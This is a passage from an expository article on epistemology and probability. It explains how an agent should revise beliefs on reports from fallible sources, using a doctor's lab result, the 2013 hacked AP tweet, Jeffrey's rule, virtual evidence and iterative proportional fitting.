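The doctor could also keep her belief and reject the letter. In Makinson's *screened revision* (1997), the agent has a set of core beliefs that no report can remove, and she accepts a report only if it is consistent with them. Suppose the doctor believes that only people with the gene can get X and that the patient doesn't have the gene. If both are core beliefs, she must reject the letter. If only the first is a core belief, she can accept the letter and conclude that he has the gene.

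*Credibility-limited revision* instead starts with a set of credible statements. The agent revises her beliefs in the usual way if the reported statement is in this set, and otherwise changes nothing. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) develops a version in which the agent ignores any report that would destabilize her beliefs. This version gives up success (the requirement that she accept whatever is reported) to preserve consistency.

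In *selective revision*, an agent accepts only a weaker statement that follows from the report, rather than accepting or rejecting all of it. For example, someone who hears that a flying blue taxi caused an accident might believe only that a blue taxi caused it. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends this approach from reports that correct a mistaken view of the world to reports that the world has changed.

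Bonanno (2019), in *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision*, adds a category between credible and rejected information, called *allowable* information, which the agent takes seriously without believing it. Suppose a detective has three suspects, Ann, Bob and Carla, and believes Ann is innocent because of her impeccable past. New evidence then points to Ann. If the detective treats the evidence as credible, he comes to believe she is guilty. If he rejects it, he still believes she is innocent. If he treats it as allowable, he stops believing she is innocent but doesn't conclude that she is guilty. Allowable information has no effect on someone who already considered it possible.

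These rules sort reports by what they say, but people also consider who is speaking. Bonanno mentions a false story from 2016 that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump for president, which many readers dismissed as fake news. Many of them would have believed the same statement if the Vatican had announced it. To reflect this difference, an agent needs a separate set of credible statements for each source, or some other measure of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dynamic epistemic logic describes attitudes ranging from a young child's complete trust in her parents, through provisional acceptance, to distrust that still allows that the information may be true.

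Refusing a report may also require the agent to revise her view of its source. The doctor has the letter, so she can't deny that the laboratory reported X. If she still believes that the patient does not have X, she must give up her belief that the laboratory never reports it falsely. Credibility-limited revision leaves all her beliefs unchanged, including that one, so they become inconsistent as soon as she adds the fact that the laboratory reported X.

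### What each remedy demands

The remedies require different things of the doctor before the letter arrives, and they leave her with different opinions about the symptom.

| Remedy | What she needs beyond one ordinary distribution | Her view of Y after the report of X |
|---|---|---|
| Small positive prior | Nothing for four possibilities, but infinitesimals for some infinite sets | Probability 0.8 |
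| Popper function or fallback list | Probabilities conditional on statements she has ruled out | Probability 0.8 |
| Plausibility ordering | An ordering of all the possibilities, which replaces the probabilities | Believes it |
| Refusal | Core beliefs or a set of credible statements, perhaps for each source | Unchanged |

A plausibility ordering is easier to supply than a list of exact probabilities, but it loses information. The doctor believes outright that the symptom is present, and would do so whether it occurred in 51% or 99% of people with the condition.

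A small positive prior and a fallback list both give the symptom a probability of 0.8, but they lead the doctor to respond differently to a fallible source. Suppose the laboratory has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-report rate of one in a million. If her prior for X is 0.00001, its report raises X to about 0.9. If her first distribution gives X zero, she stays at zero, because that distribution allows for the report being a laboratory error. Most people who say they have ruled something out would change their minds if enough good sources contradicted them, so a small positive prior usually describes them better. Fallback distributions suit someone who does give a statement zero probability but knows what she would think if it turned out to be true.

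## Can a report accepted as certain be given up later?

Suppose the doctor accepts the laboratory's letter and gives condition X a probability of 1. A week later the laboratory writes again: its staff mixed up two samples, and the first letter was about somebody else's blood. She should now go back to where she started, at 0.05, but conditioning can't take her there. The proof is two lines long. Let C be any statement with probability 1, and E any evidence with a probability above zero. Then

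P(not C and E) ≤ P(not C) = 0, and so

P(C | E) = 1 − P(not C and E) / P(E) = 1.

If she conditions on the news of the mix-up, she will believe that the laboratory tested the wrong blood and that her patient has X anyway. If she had also ruled out a mix-up, she can't condition on the news.

If the doctor assigns a probability of 1 to her patient having X, she should also be willing to bet her house against one cent on it, because she gives losing the bet a probability of zero. Hardly any doctor would take that bet based on a letter from even a very good laboratory.

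A probability of 1 can also represent two different states of mind, which Levi (1999) distinguishes in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability that the game will end is 1, yet it might go on forever. Levi calls an agent "almost certain" of such a statement. He reserves "full belief" for statements whose falsehood she doesn't regard as a serious possibility. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and pays $100 if the game ends. Its expected profit is zero, but an almost certain agent sees one way to lose and no way to gain, while a full believer sees no way to lose. The doctor who thinks the letter can't be false is a full believer.

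### Today's certainty and tomorrow's report

AGM belief revision has a similar problem, because its success postulate requires an agent to accept every new report, even one that contradicts the previous one. In *How to Expand your Beliefs in an Uncertain World*, Hartmann and Bovens ask what could justify this. The natural defense is that the theory idealizes by treating every source as fully reliable. They compare this idealized case to God telling Abraham that Sarah would bear a child, which Abraham had to believe despite her age.

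But if every source had always been fully reliable, no report about an unchanging fact could contradict an earlier one. So the idealization must be that the present source cannot err, although past sources may have. Suppose one laboratory reports on Monday that the patient has X, and another reports on Tuesday that he does not. The doctor must treat the first laboratory as fully reliable on Monday, then treat the same report as fallible on Tuesday. Hartmann and Bovens call this inconsistent, because the report either came from a fully reliable source or did not.

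A defender can reply that the theory describes a single revision, so Tuesday's report falls outside it. Hartmann and Bovens answer that the theory then can't be used to decide how to change beliefs as reports arrive over time. The defender's reply does fit the original theory. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) note in *When is an example a counterexample?* that the AGM postulates leave open how a second revision should relate to the first when the second report contradicts what the agent has come to believe. Theories of repeated revision need a better defense. One is to assume only that each new source is more reliable than all the earlier ones. The doctor can then accept Monday's report and drop it on Tuesday without contradicting herself about either laboratory, but sources seldom arrive in order of reliability.

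Hartmann and Bovens prefer to let acceptance depend on both the source and the claim. They imagine a newcomer standing in for an expert at a lecture on Greenland's wildlife. A listener might believe the newcomer's report of a colony of elk but not a report of wild boars, though she would believe the latter from the expert. She wouldn't believe a report of armadillos from either of them.

In one model, an agent believes a set of statements if the probability that all of them are true is high enough, say 0.8. Each source is 20 times as likely to report a statement if it is true as if it is false. Suppose two reports give a probability of 0.85 that both are true. If a third report fits well with them, the probability that all three are true is 0.99, and the agent accepts it. If it fits badly, that probability is only 0.76, and she doesn't accept it. The badly fitting report also lowers the probability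 of the original pair from 0.85 to 0.83. A few more like it could lower the pair's probability below the threshold, and she would then give up beliefs she had accepted.

### What the 1 could mean

A probability of 1 can mean a permanent commitment, which is the literal definition of hard evidence. Such a commitment suits the fact that the letter arrived. It also does no harm in a calculation that the doctor will finish and discard before more evidence comes in. But it doesn't suit the letter's content if she will go on treating the patient for years.

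The probability of 1 could instead be a working assumption, which she keeps for as long as she trusts the source. Isaac Levi's philosophy comes closest to this. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, explains that Levi thinks an agent can be absolutely sure of her present beliefs and still acknowledge that new evidence might lead her to give them up. In one of Levi's examples, President Bush and his associates presumably regarded it as settled before the invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. They saw no serious possibility that he lacked them, and so no point in letting the inspectors continue, but they later changed their minds about whether he had them.

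To make this work, Levi divides an agent's state of mind into her full beliefs and her *confirmational commitment*, a rule that gives her probabilities for every set of full beliefs she might come to hold. The doctor's rule might give the symptom, Y, a probability of 0.8 if she fully believes that the patient has X, and 0.135 if she fully believes only that the letter concerned someone else. When she withdraws her belief in X, she adopts the probabilities that go with her remaining full beliefs. She does not condition, so the two-line proof doesn't apply.

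It is harder to explain why an inquirer should ever give up a full belief. She is certain that X is true, so giving it up looks like losing a truth she might never recover. Levi's answer, as Olsson describes it, is that she should try to avoid error only in her next change of belief, not in later ones. Dropping X adds no false belief, so it carries no risk of error at that step, and she may expect to learn more in the end by reopening the question.

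This doesn't cover the case where the doctor trusts two laboratories, automatically accepts both letters, and finds that she believes both X and not X. Levi calls this state "epistemic hell" because inconsistent beliefs are useless for deciding anything, including which of them to drop. In *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, Levi (2003) concedes to Olsson that she can't get out by a deliberate decision, but she can follow a routine she designed while her beliefs were still consistent. For example, she might decide in advance to suspend judgment and order a third test if two trusted laboratories ever disagree. This plan is sensible, but a doctor who makes it already suspects that a laboratory she trusts could be wrong, and it would be simpler to give that possibility a small probability.

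The philosopher Richard Jeffrey would have advised her to do so. On his view, called *radical probabilism*, the probability of 1 is at best an idealization. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes the view as rejecting the dogma that only learning certainties can justify a change of belief. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey says that conditioning on a statement is right exactly when the agent now fully believes it and its relevance to everything else is unchanged. The second requirement can fail even for a fully reliable source, as it did when the laboratory was better at detecting X in patients with the symptom.

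*Probability all the Way Up* adds that updating can't turn a probability into a certainty unless the data logically rule out every alternative. A laboratory's letter never logically rules out that the patient is healthy, so the doctor's certainty about X rests on what she already assumed about the laboratory.

A radical probabilist would raise the probability of X to about 0.999 and let later evidence lower it again. Jeffrey's rule, a generalization of conditioning, allows such a change even when the agent has not become certain of any statement. Levi treats this as a change in the agent's confirmational commitment and recommends against it. In everyday decisions, a probability of 0.999 and a revocable probability of 1 lead to much the same choices. When the stakes are very high, the choices can differ, because only the agent at 0.999 has a reason to refuse to bet her house on X.

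### Keeping the letter separate from what it says

The doctor can avoid the problem by entering the letter itself as her evidence and including in her model a way the letter could be wrong. Suppose the laboratory never errs about the blood it tests, but mixes up samples once in 1,000 cases. After a mix-up, it reports on a random stranger, who has X with probability 0.05, the same as her patient.

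| Possibility | Before | Chance of a letter reporting X | Before × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, right sample | 0.04995 | 1 | 0.04995 |
| X, wrong sample | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.0000025 |
| No X, right sample | 0.94905 | 0 | 0 |
| No X, wrong sample | 0.00095 | 0.05 | 0.0000475 |

The last column adds up to 0.05, so the letter raises her probability for X to 0.0499525 / 0.05, or about 0.999. If she then learns for certain that the laboratory mixed up the samples, only the two "wrong sample" rows remain. Their probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 19, so her probability for X returns to exactly 0.05.

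| What she has learned | X and Y, letter kept separate | X and Y, content entered as certain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 and 0.135 | 0.05 and 0.135 |
| The letter | 0.999 and 0.799 | 1 and 0.8 |
| The mix-up | 0.05 and 0.135 | 1 and 0.8 |

The two methods are almost indistinguishable until the laboratory admits its mistake. The doctor who kept the letter separate from its contents can then use ordinary conditioning to return to her earlier opinions about both the symptom and the condition.

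A retraction is also a report and may be wrong. Suppose the laboratory catches 90% of its mix-ups, and wrongly announces a mix-up in one of every 100,000 cases where it tested the right blood. Its second letter multiplies the odds of a mix-up by 90,000, from 1 to 999 to about 90 to 1. Her probability for X falls to 0.06, slightly above where it began, because the first letter might still have been right.

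None of this works if she gives a mix-up a probability of exactly zero. If she has kept a record of her original probabilities, she can still start again without the first letter, but that means replacing her model rather than updating within it.

### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a leading news agency, reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. Hackers had taken over the account. Silverstein (2013), in *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking*, quotes figures showing that the Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,549 between 1:08 and 1:10, then recovered by 1:13. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the drop briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500. According to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions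 at White House* (2013), AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and the White House press secretary told reporters that the president was fine.

iTnews' *Associated Press Twitter hack moves markets* reports that people blamed automated trading for the plunge. Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, cite a former trader who held responsible the programs that monitor news sites and trade by preset rules. Prices can't show what any one program did, and the quick recovery may have come from other traders buying. But a rule that sells whenever the AP reports an attack treats the report's content as a fact, and has no place for the possibility that someone else is using the account.

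The AP's record of accuracy was little help here in judging how likely a stranger was to be writing in its journalists' name. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false message never appeared on the AP's news wire, which media outlets around the world use as a source. A trader who recognized that a tweet from the AP's account might not be from the AP could have checked the wire and counted the message's absence there as evidence of a hoax.

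Jiang and colleagues use the case to distinguish what an agent trusts from what she believes. They describe three possible worlds. In the first, the White House is safe and the AP tweets about a wedding. In the second, it is safe but the tweet falsely reports explosions. In the third, the tweet reports explosions and they are real. A reader who sees the explosion tweet can rule out the first world, but she can't tell from the tweet whether it is true. If she trusts the account, she considers only worlds where its tweets are accurate, so she believes the explosions happened. The false-report world is still in the model, and she considers it again as soon as she stops trusting the account.

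The AP then announces from another account that the first was hacked. If the reader trusts both accounts, her beliefs become inconsistent, because no possible world is left in which both are accurate. Jiang and colleagues say she must then change what she trusts, but they leave open how. Here the choice is easy, because the White House supported the correction and the hack explains the false tweet. If nothing distinguished the two trusted sources, she could not use the logic to choose between them.

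### One source beyond doubt

Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, propose a way to decide which sources to stop trusting. Their framework has one completely reliable source and others whose expertise the agent doesn't know.

A blood test, the completely reliable source, shows that patient 1 has condition X. Dr. A then says that patient 2 also has X, and Dr. B says that he doesn't. A source has expertise on X if it can tell every situation with X from every situation without it. Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest and make false reports only where they lack expertise, so the agent knows that the two doctors can't both be experts on X, but she has no reason yet to prefer either.

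The agent then learns that Dr. A had earlier said that patient 1 did *not* have X. This contradicts the test, so she now knows that Dr. A lacks expertise on X. If she presumes that sources are experts unless she knows otherwise, she will trust Dr. B and believe that patient 2 doesn't have X. If Dr. B had said nothing, the agent would at first have believed Dr. A about patient 2, then withdrawn that belief because of Dr. A's mistake about patient 1, even though nobody had contradicted Dr. A about patient 2.

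The framework keeps two lists for each patient, one of what the agent knows and one of what she believes. She never gives up anything she knows, such as the test result. She may give up beliefs that depend on an ordinary source's expertise, and the success postulate doesn't hold for such sources. She reaches the same conclusions whatever the order of the reports, even if Dr. A's mistake comes to light first. This answers Hartmann and Bovens's complaint, because a report's authority now depends on who made it, not on whether it is the latest.

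The guarantee of consistency no longer holds if the completely reliable source contradicts itself. The framework therefore can't represent a laboratory that withdraws its own result, unless the agent treats the laboratory as an ordinary source from the start. The framework also assumes that sources are honest, which excludes the AP case, where hackers posted the false tweet rather than journalists writing about something they didn't understand.

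### When trusted reports conflict

What an agent should believe can depend heavily on how reports are related, as in a puzzle from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that Pacuit and colleagues analyze. Someone flips two fair coins and puts each in its own box. Alice reports that the coin in box 1 shows heads, and Bert reports the same of the coin in box 2. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable than Alice and Bert, then report tails in box 1 and box 2 respectively. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that the coin in box 1 shows heads. The puzzle is what the agent should now believe about box 2.

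It seems obvious that the agent should believe the coin in box 2 shows tails, since Dora is more reliable than Bert and Elmer said nothing about that box. But under one proposed postulate for repeated revision, an agent who learns something and then learns something incompatible with it should end up as if she had learned only the later thing. Elmer's report is incompatible with "both coins show tails," so she must discard all of that, including Dora's report about box 2. She is left with Alice's and Bert's reports, plus Elmer's agreement about box 1, and concludes that both coins show heads.

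Pacuit and colleagues reply that the answer depends on whether the witnesses err independently, which the story doesn't specify. They give the agent a probability for every combination of coins and reports, and let her condition on who said what. In one case, all the witnesses err independently, with odds of error of 1 to 10 for Alice and Bert, 1 to 100 for Carla and Dora, and 1 to 1,000 for Elmer. In the other, the reports in each pair tend to be right or wrong together. With matching numbers in their formula for this second case, Dora has about a 1 in 900 chance of being wrong, but a 1 in 11 chance if Carla is wrong.

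| Coins after Elmer's report | Independent reports | Reports that stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Heads in box 1, tails in box 2 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Tails in box 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the right-hand column, Elmer's report makes it very likely that Carla was wrong, which undermines Dora. Bert's earlier report then outweighs Dora's, because Elmer has confirmed Bert's partner, Alice.

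Pacuit and colleagues also construct a case in which Carla's and Dora's reports are independent of each other, yet Elmer's report still overturns both. Carla and Dora use the same method, and Elmer almost always defers to Carla unless he suspects that something is wrong with the method. He suspects this only when both of them are mistaken, so his disagreement with Carla is a sign that Dora is wrong too.

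Stalnaker did call his witnesses independent, and on the most natural reading of that word the answer is tails. Pacuit and colleagues object that he didn't say which kind of independence he meant. Their models also show the problem with applying the postulate here. It covers incompatible pieces of information, but Carla's *saying* tails is compatible with Elmer's *saying* heads. The conflict arises only if the agent takes in what was reported and forgets who reported it, the same shortcut that fails in the Monty Hall problem. Pacuit and colleagues suggest counting an example against a theory of belief revision only if the theory still gives the wrong answer in a model that includes the reports, or if any such model would be contrived.

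They concede that their solution may not satisfy researchers who want a truly dynamic theory, which Hartmann and Bovens found missing in AGM. The agent in their models never revises her assumptions about the witnesses. Before anyone speaks, she decides how likely each report would be in every situation, and then she only conditions on the reports she hears. She can abandon Carla's report when Elmer contradicts it only because she allowed from the start that Carla might be wrong.

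## How is a reported probability worked into an agent's beliefs?

Many sources report a probability instead of a plain fact. Suppose the laboratory tests the doctor's patient and writes, "X has probability 0.7." In *Coherently updating degrees of belief*, Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2021) quote the evidence scholar David Schum, who asked how anyone can apply Bayes' rule when the evidence is a probability distribution and not a proposition. They note that most forensic writing on probability does not discuss this question.

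The doctor could condition on the letter itself, but she would need to know how often the laboratory writes "0.7" about patients who have X, and how often it does so about patients who don't. She will rarely know this, so she needs a shortcut, and the right one depends on what the laboratory means by 0.7.

### A verdict or a signal

The number may be the laboratory's verdict on the patient, all things considered. In that case the doctor drops her own 0.05 and adopts 0.7. *Jeffrey's rule* then gives her new probability for any other statement A. If q is the reported probability of X,

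new P(A) = q × P(A | X) + (1 − q) × P(A | not X),

where the conditional probabilities are her old ones. If q is 1, this is ordinary conditioning. Her probability for the symptom, Y, becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

Or the number may measure only how strongly the laboratory's signal points to X, leaving the doctor to combine it with her prior. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for this is *virtual evidence*. He adds an imaginary event to the model, whose probability depends only on whether X is true, and then conditions on that event. If it is λ times as probable when X is true as when X is false,

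new P(A) = (λ × P(A and X) + P(A and not X)) / (λ × P(X) + P(not X)).

Reading "0.7" as a likelihood ratio gives λ = 7/3. The doctor's probability for X then rises from 0.05 to about 0.11 (her odds go from 1:19 to 7:57), and her probability for Y rises from 0.135 to about 0.18.

Optical character recognition is a natural source of virtual evidence. In an example from Ben Mrad and colleagues, a program processes a blurred letter and gives its image a probability of 0.8 if the writer meant "v", 0.4 if she meant "u" and 0.1 if she meant "n". These numbers don't need to add up to 1, because only their ratios matter. They also don't reflect how common each letter is, so the reader has to supply that. If "u" is three times as common as "v" in the language of the text, "u" is the better guess, although the image looks more like a "v".

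Any single use of Jeffrey's rule can be rewritten as virtual evidence. Ben Mrad and colleagues convert it by dividing each reported probability by its prior. Here the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.05 to 0.3/0.95, or about 44 to 1. A doctor who adopts the laboratory's 0.7 therefore treats its letter as much stronger evidence than a doctor who reads it as a ratio of 7 to 3.

The conversion also shows that she should ask the laboratory what probability it started from. If it started at 0.5 and its test results took it to 0.7, the results have a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. If it started at 0.05, as she did, the ratio is about 44 to 1, and she should also end at 0.7. If it started at 0.2, the ratio is about 9 to 1, and she should end at about 0.33. This assumes that the laboratory's evidence doesn't overlap with her own.

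### Correction and improvement

Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One’s Mind*, compares the two rules using the example of a disease that affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease, a weighted average of the probability after a positive result, about 15%, and after a negative one, about 0.1%. Virtual evidence gives only 3%.

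The gap arises because the two methods give different probabilities that the test was positive. Before looking, the reader should have given a positive result a probability of only about 6%. Combining that with a ratio of 80 to 20 raises it to about 20%, whereas Jeffrey's rule sets it at 80%. If "80% certain" describes only what the reader could make out by eye, 3% is correct. If the reader has already allowed for the rarity of positive results and is still 80% certain, 12% is correct.

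Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as *correction*, in which the agent adjusts to a new state of affairs that may surprise her, and Pearl's as *improvement*, in which she smoothly factors additional evidence into what she already believed. Under Jeffrey's rule, a report that matches the agent's own probability changes nothing, so a letter reporting 0.05 would leave the doctor's probability at 0.05. The letter would have to report 0.5 to have no effect under Pearl's rule of virtual evidence, because only a report that favors neither side leaves her beliefs unchanged.

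This gives a quick way to test a reading of the reported number. If the doctor took "0.05" as a likelihood ratio of 1 to 19, her probability for X would fall to 0.003, even though the laboratory's number apparently matched her own. That would be absurd if the laboratory meant its number as a verdict. Jacobs admits that the distinction between correction and improvement is vague and offers no procedure for choosing between them. She suggests that an agent might mix the two results, giving Jeffrey's more weight the more novel the evidence is. Without a way to measure novelty, it is hard to see how the agent would set the weight.

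### When Jeffrey's rule gives the wrong answer

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the report changes the probability of X but not the probability of anything else given X. Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel (2001), in *Soft Evidential Update for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*, explain how to check this with Pearl's extension of an example from Jeffrey. Someone thinks a piece of cloth is green, blue or violet with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. After seeing it by candlelight, she changes these to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The cloth's value depends on its color, and if she knew the color, seeing the cloth by candlelight would give her no further information about its value. She can therefore use Jeffrey's rule to update her beliefs about the value.

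She can't use Jeffrey's rule to work out what type of candle is burning. The candle and the cloth's color were independent beforehand, so the rule would leave her beliefs about the candle unchanged. But how the cloth looked depended on both, so if she knows that the cloth is violet and it looked green, she has learned something about the candle. To check whether the rule applies, she can add the evidence to the network as a separate node and see whether it is independent of the statement in question, given the statement whose probability was reported.

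The doctor's case fails this check if the laboratory examined the patient for the symptom before it arrived at 0.7. Its letter would then be evidence about Y as well as X, and 0.59 would no longer be the right probability for Y.

### Can later evidence change the number?

Suppose the doctor has adopted 0.7 and then sees for herself that the patient has the symptom. Ben Mrad and colleagues divide reported probabilities into *fixed probabilistic evidence* and *not-fixed probabilistic evidence*. Both replace the prior, but later evidence can change only the not-fixed kind.

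| How the doctor reads "0.7" | X after the report | Y after the report | X once she observes Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual evidence, 7 to 3 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Not-fixed verdict | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Fixed verdict | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The not-fixed result comes from ordinary conditioning, 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 0.95. It is right if the laboratory did not know about the symptom. If the laboratory had already taken the symptom into account, raising the probability of X to 0.95 would count it twice.

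Fixed evidence also suits a number that describes a group. Ben Mrad and colleagues imagine a survey of a factory which finds that half the workers suffer from shortness of breath and a tenth smoke. Nothing else the researchers learn about the factory can change these figures as facts about the workforce. The figures are not fixed, however, as probabilities for an individual worker, Mr. Flipo. Without further information, his probability of smoking is 0.1, but learning that he recently visited Asia, which bears on his risk of lung disease, may change the probabilities of both his smoking and his shortness of breath.

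The researchers could also learn about Mr. Flipo's trip before they read the survey. In that case, they can't simply set his probability of smoking to 0.1. The survey didn't account for the trip, so its figure doesn't reflect all the relevant evidence about him.

Software can make it easy to enter the wrong kind of evidence. Ben Mrad and colleagues surveyed 12 programs for Bayesian networks in 2014 and found only one that handled all four kinds of evidence (hard, virtual, not-fixed and fixed). Four programs used the name "soft evidence" for virtual evidence, although the term originally meant fixed evidence. A doctor who entered 0.7 and 0.3 under that label, expecting the probability of X to become 0.7, would have got 0.11.

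### Why the order of reports can matter

Suppose one laboratory reports a probability of 0.7 for X and another reports 0.4. If the doctor applies Jeffrey's rule to each letter as it arrives, she ends with the probability in the letter she opens last. If she instead treats the reports as virtual evidence, she multiplies her odds by 7/3 and by 4/6, and ends at about 0.08 in either order. She should multiply the ratios only if the laboratories' errors are independent.

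Order can also matter when the reports concern different statements. Suppose the laboratory gives X a probability of 0.7 and a specialist gives the symptom, Y, a probability of 0.7.

| Method | Final probability of X | Final probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule, X and then Y | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Jeffrey's rule, Y and then X | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Virtual evidence, either order | 0.18 | 0.33 |

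Whichever report she takes in last under Jeffrey's rule, it disturbs the one before it, because X and Y are connected.

Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity to order is a defect. Peng, Zhang and Pan (2010), in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences*, describe the view that it is not, because if each report takes everything into account, a later one should supersede an earlier one. They disagree, arguing that each report is a true observation of a distribution and that the final beliefs should respect all of them. The first view fits not-fixed evidence and the second fits fixed evidence, so the two sides seem to have different kinds of report in mind. Jacobs adds that sensitivity to order may be an advantage in a model of human thinking. People who hear that Alice is pregnant and then that Bob visits her may form a different picture from people who hear the two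 sentences in reverse.

### Satisfying several reports at once

If both reports are fixed, the doctor needs a distribution that gives X and Y a probability of 0.7 each. *Iterative proportional fitting* finds one by applying Jeffrey's rule to each report in turn, over and over. At each step she multiplies the probability of every possibility by

reported probability / current probability,

using the figures for X in possibilities where X is true and those for its negation elsewhere. She then does the same for Y.

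| Step | X and Y | X without Y | Y without X | Neither | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Set X to 0.7 | 0.560 | 0.140 | 0.030 | 0.270 | 0.700 | 0.590 |
| Set Y to 0.7 | 0.664 | 0.102 | 0.036 | 0.198 | 0.767 | 0.700 |
| Set X to 0.7 | 0.606 | 0.094 | 0.046 | 0.254 | 0.700 | 0.652 |
| Set Y to 0.7 | 0.651 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.219 | 0.732 | 0.700 |
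| Limit | 0.636 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.236 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Valtorta and colleagues happen to use the same figures to illustrate the step from the second row to the third. Each correction changes the other total, but by less each time, and after seven rounds both totals are within 0.001 of 0.7. The doctor reaches the same limit if she starts with Y.

The method converges whenever some distribution satisfies all the reports and none of them gives a positive probability to something the agent had ruled out. Many distributions may satisfy the reports. The procedure picks the one closest to the prior, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the sum over all possibilities of

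new probability × log(new probability / old probability).

It therefore keeps as much as possible of the agent's beliefs about how the statements are connected. Valtorta and colleagues describe an agent that carries out a small survey of people's ages and education levels, then receives accurate census figures for age and for education separately. Multiplying the two sets of census figures would match both, but it would treat age and education as independent and discard the survey's information about how they are related. Iterative proportional fitting matches the census figures and keeps that information. If the agent had already considered age and education independent, a single round of fitting would be enough.

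Kim, Valtorta and Vomlel (2004), in *A Prototypical System for Soft Evidential Update*, give an example from horse breeding. A horse called John has an inherited disease, which makes it very likely that exactly one of his ancestors Ann and Eric carries the gene. The probability is 0.62 for Ann and 0.39 for Eric. Reports then set each probability to 0.5. If the two were treated as independent, the probability that both are carriers would be 0.25. Revising the prior to match the reports keeps that probability close to zero, so it remains nearly certain that exactly one is a carrier. If the two reports of 0.5 were treated as virtual evidence instead, they would leave the prior unchanged.

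### When fixed reports conflict

If one report gives X a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.4, no distribution can match both. A conflict can be harder to spot, as when one source gives X a probability of 0.4 and another gives "X and Y" a probability of 0.5. When reports conflict, iterative proportional fitting never converges. In the first example, the probability of X alternates between 0.7 and 0.4.

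Peng and colleagues discuss several remedies. The simplest is to average the distributions in the cycle, which here gives X a probability of 0.55. In more complicated cases, the result may depend on the order of the reports. Another method, GEMA, weights each report by its credibility and seeks the distribution with the smallest weighted total divergence from the reports. If the doctor gives the first laboratory twice the weight of the second, X gets a probability of 0.6. In their experiments, GEMA sometimes needed a few hundred steps and sometimes millions. Their own method, SMOOTH, also adjusts the reports, moving the current one slightly toward the current distribution at each step until the reports agree. Peng and colleagues prove that this works for two conflicting reports.

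All these methods produce a compromise, which may not be what the doctor wants. If one laboratory reports 0.7 and another reports 0.4, she was wrong to treat both numbers as fixed, because at least one of the laboratories is not the final authority on X. She could work out which to trust by modelling how each laboratory reaches its numbers, but that would take more knowledge than choosing a pair of weights.

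### Networks of publishers and subscribers

Researchers developed fixed evidence for groups of software agents that share their beliefs. Valtorta and colleagues use a design, originally due to Mark Bloemeke, in which each agent has its own Bayesian network. An agent subscribes to variables that other agents know better, publishes the ones it knows best, and keeps the rest private. Each shared variable has exactly one publisher. Whenever the publisher sends out a new distribution, every subscriber adopts it in place of its earlier belief, which Valtorta and colleagues describe as a "guess".

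The override works in only one direction, from publisher to subscriber. If the doctor's program subscribes to the laboratory's probability of 0.7 for X and then observes the symptom, its probability for X stays at 0.7, and it does not report the symptom to the laboratory. This is appropriate only if nothing the subscriber observes could improve the publisher's belief, which Valtorta and colleagues state as an assumption. They say that virtual evidence may be a better way for agents to communicate when this assumption fails.

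Ordinary updating algorithms don't guarantee that a reported probability overrides the agent's own. In a standard example, Holmes and Watson are neighbors, and rain would wet both their lawns. Holmes's lawn is certainly dry, and a publisher reports that Watson's is wet with probability 0.7. When Valtorta and colleagues ran the usual algorithm on both pieces of evidence, the probability that Watson's lawn was wet came out at 0.44, because Holmes's dry lawn made rain unlikely. Keeping it at 0.7 requires iterative proportional fitting or an equivalent method.

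A subscriber can still discount a publisher's advice. Valtorta and colleagues describe a farmer who wants to know whether a cow is pregnant and subscribes to two experts, one on urine tests and one on scans. For each test, the farmer's network has one variable for the result as the expert communicates it and another for the result as the farmer sees it. A link between the two represents the expert's reliability. The published distribution fixes only the result as the expert communicates it. The farmer could also add a common cause of both experts' advice, such as an environmental factor.

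If no chain of subscriptions leads back to its starting point, the agents eventually agree on every shared variable, but they may still count the same information twice. Suppose the laboratory publishes to two specialists, who both publish to the doctor. She receives two opinions based on the same test, and if she treats them as independent, she will be too confident. Kim and colleagues call this the "rumor problem". Their system doesn't solve it, and a subscriber who wants to avoid it needs to know who subscribes to whom.

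### Evidence about the case or information about the prior

A source that reports a probability of 0.7 may mean that 70% of the patients on the ward have X. That is information about the prior the doctor should have started from, not evidence about this particular patient. Voorbraak (1999) argues in *Probabilistic Belief Change* that the two require different operations, *conditioning* for evidence about the case and *constraining* for information about the prior.

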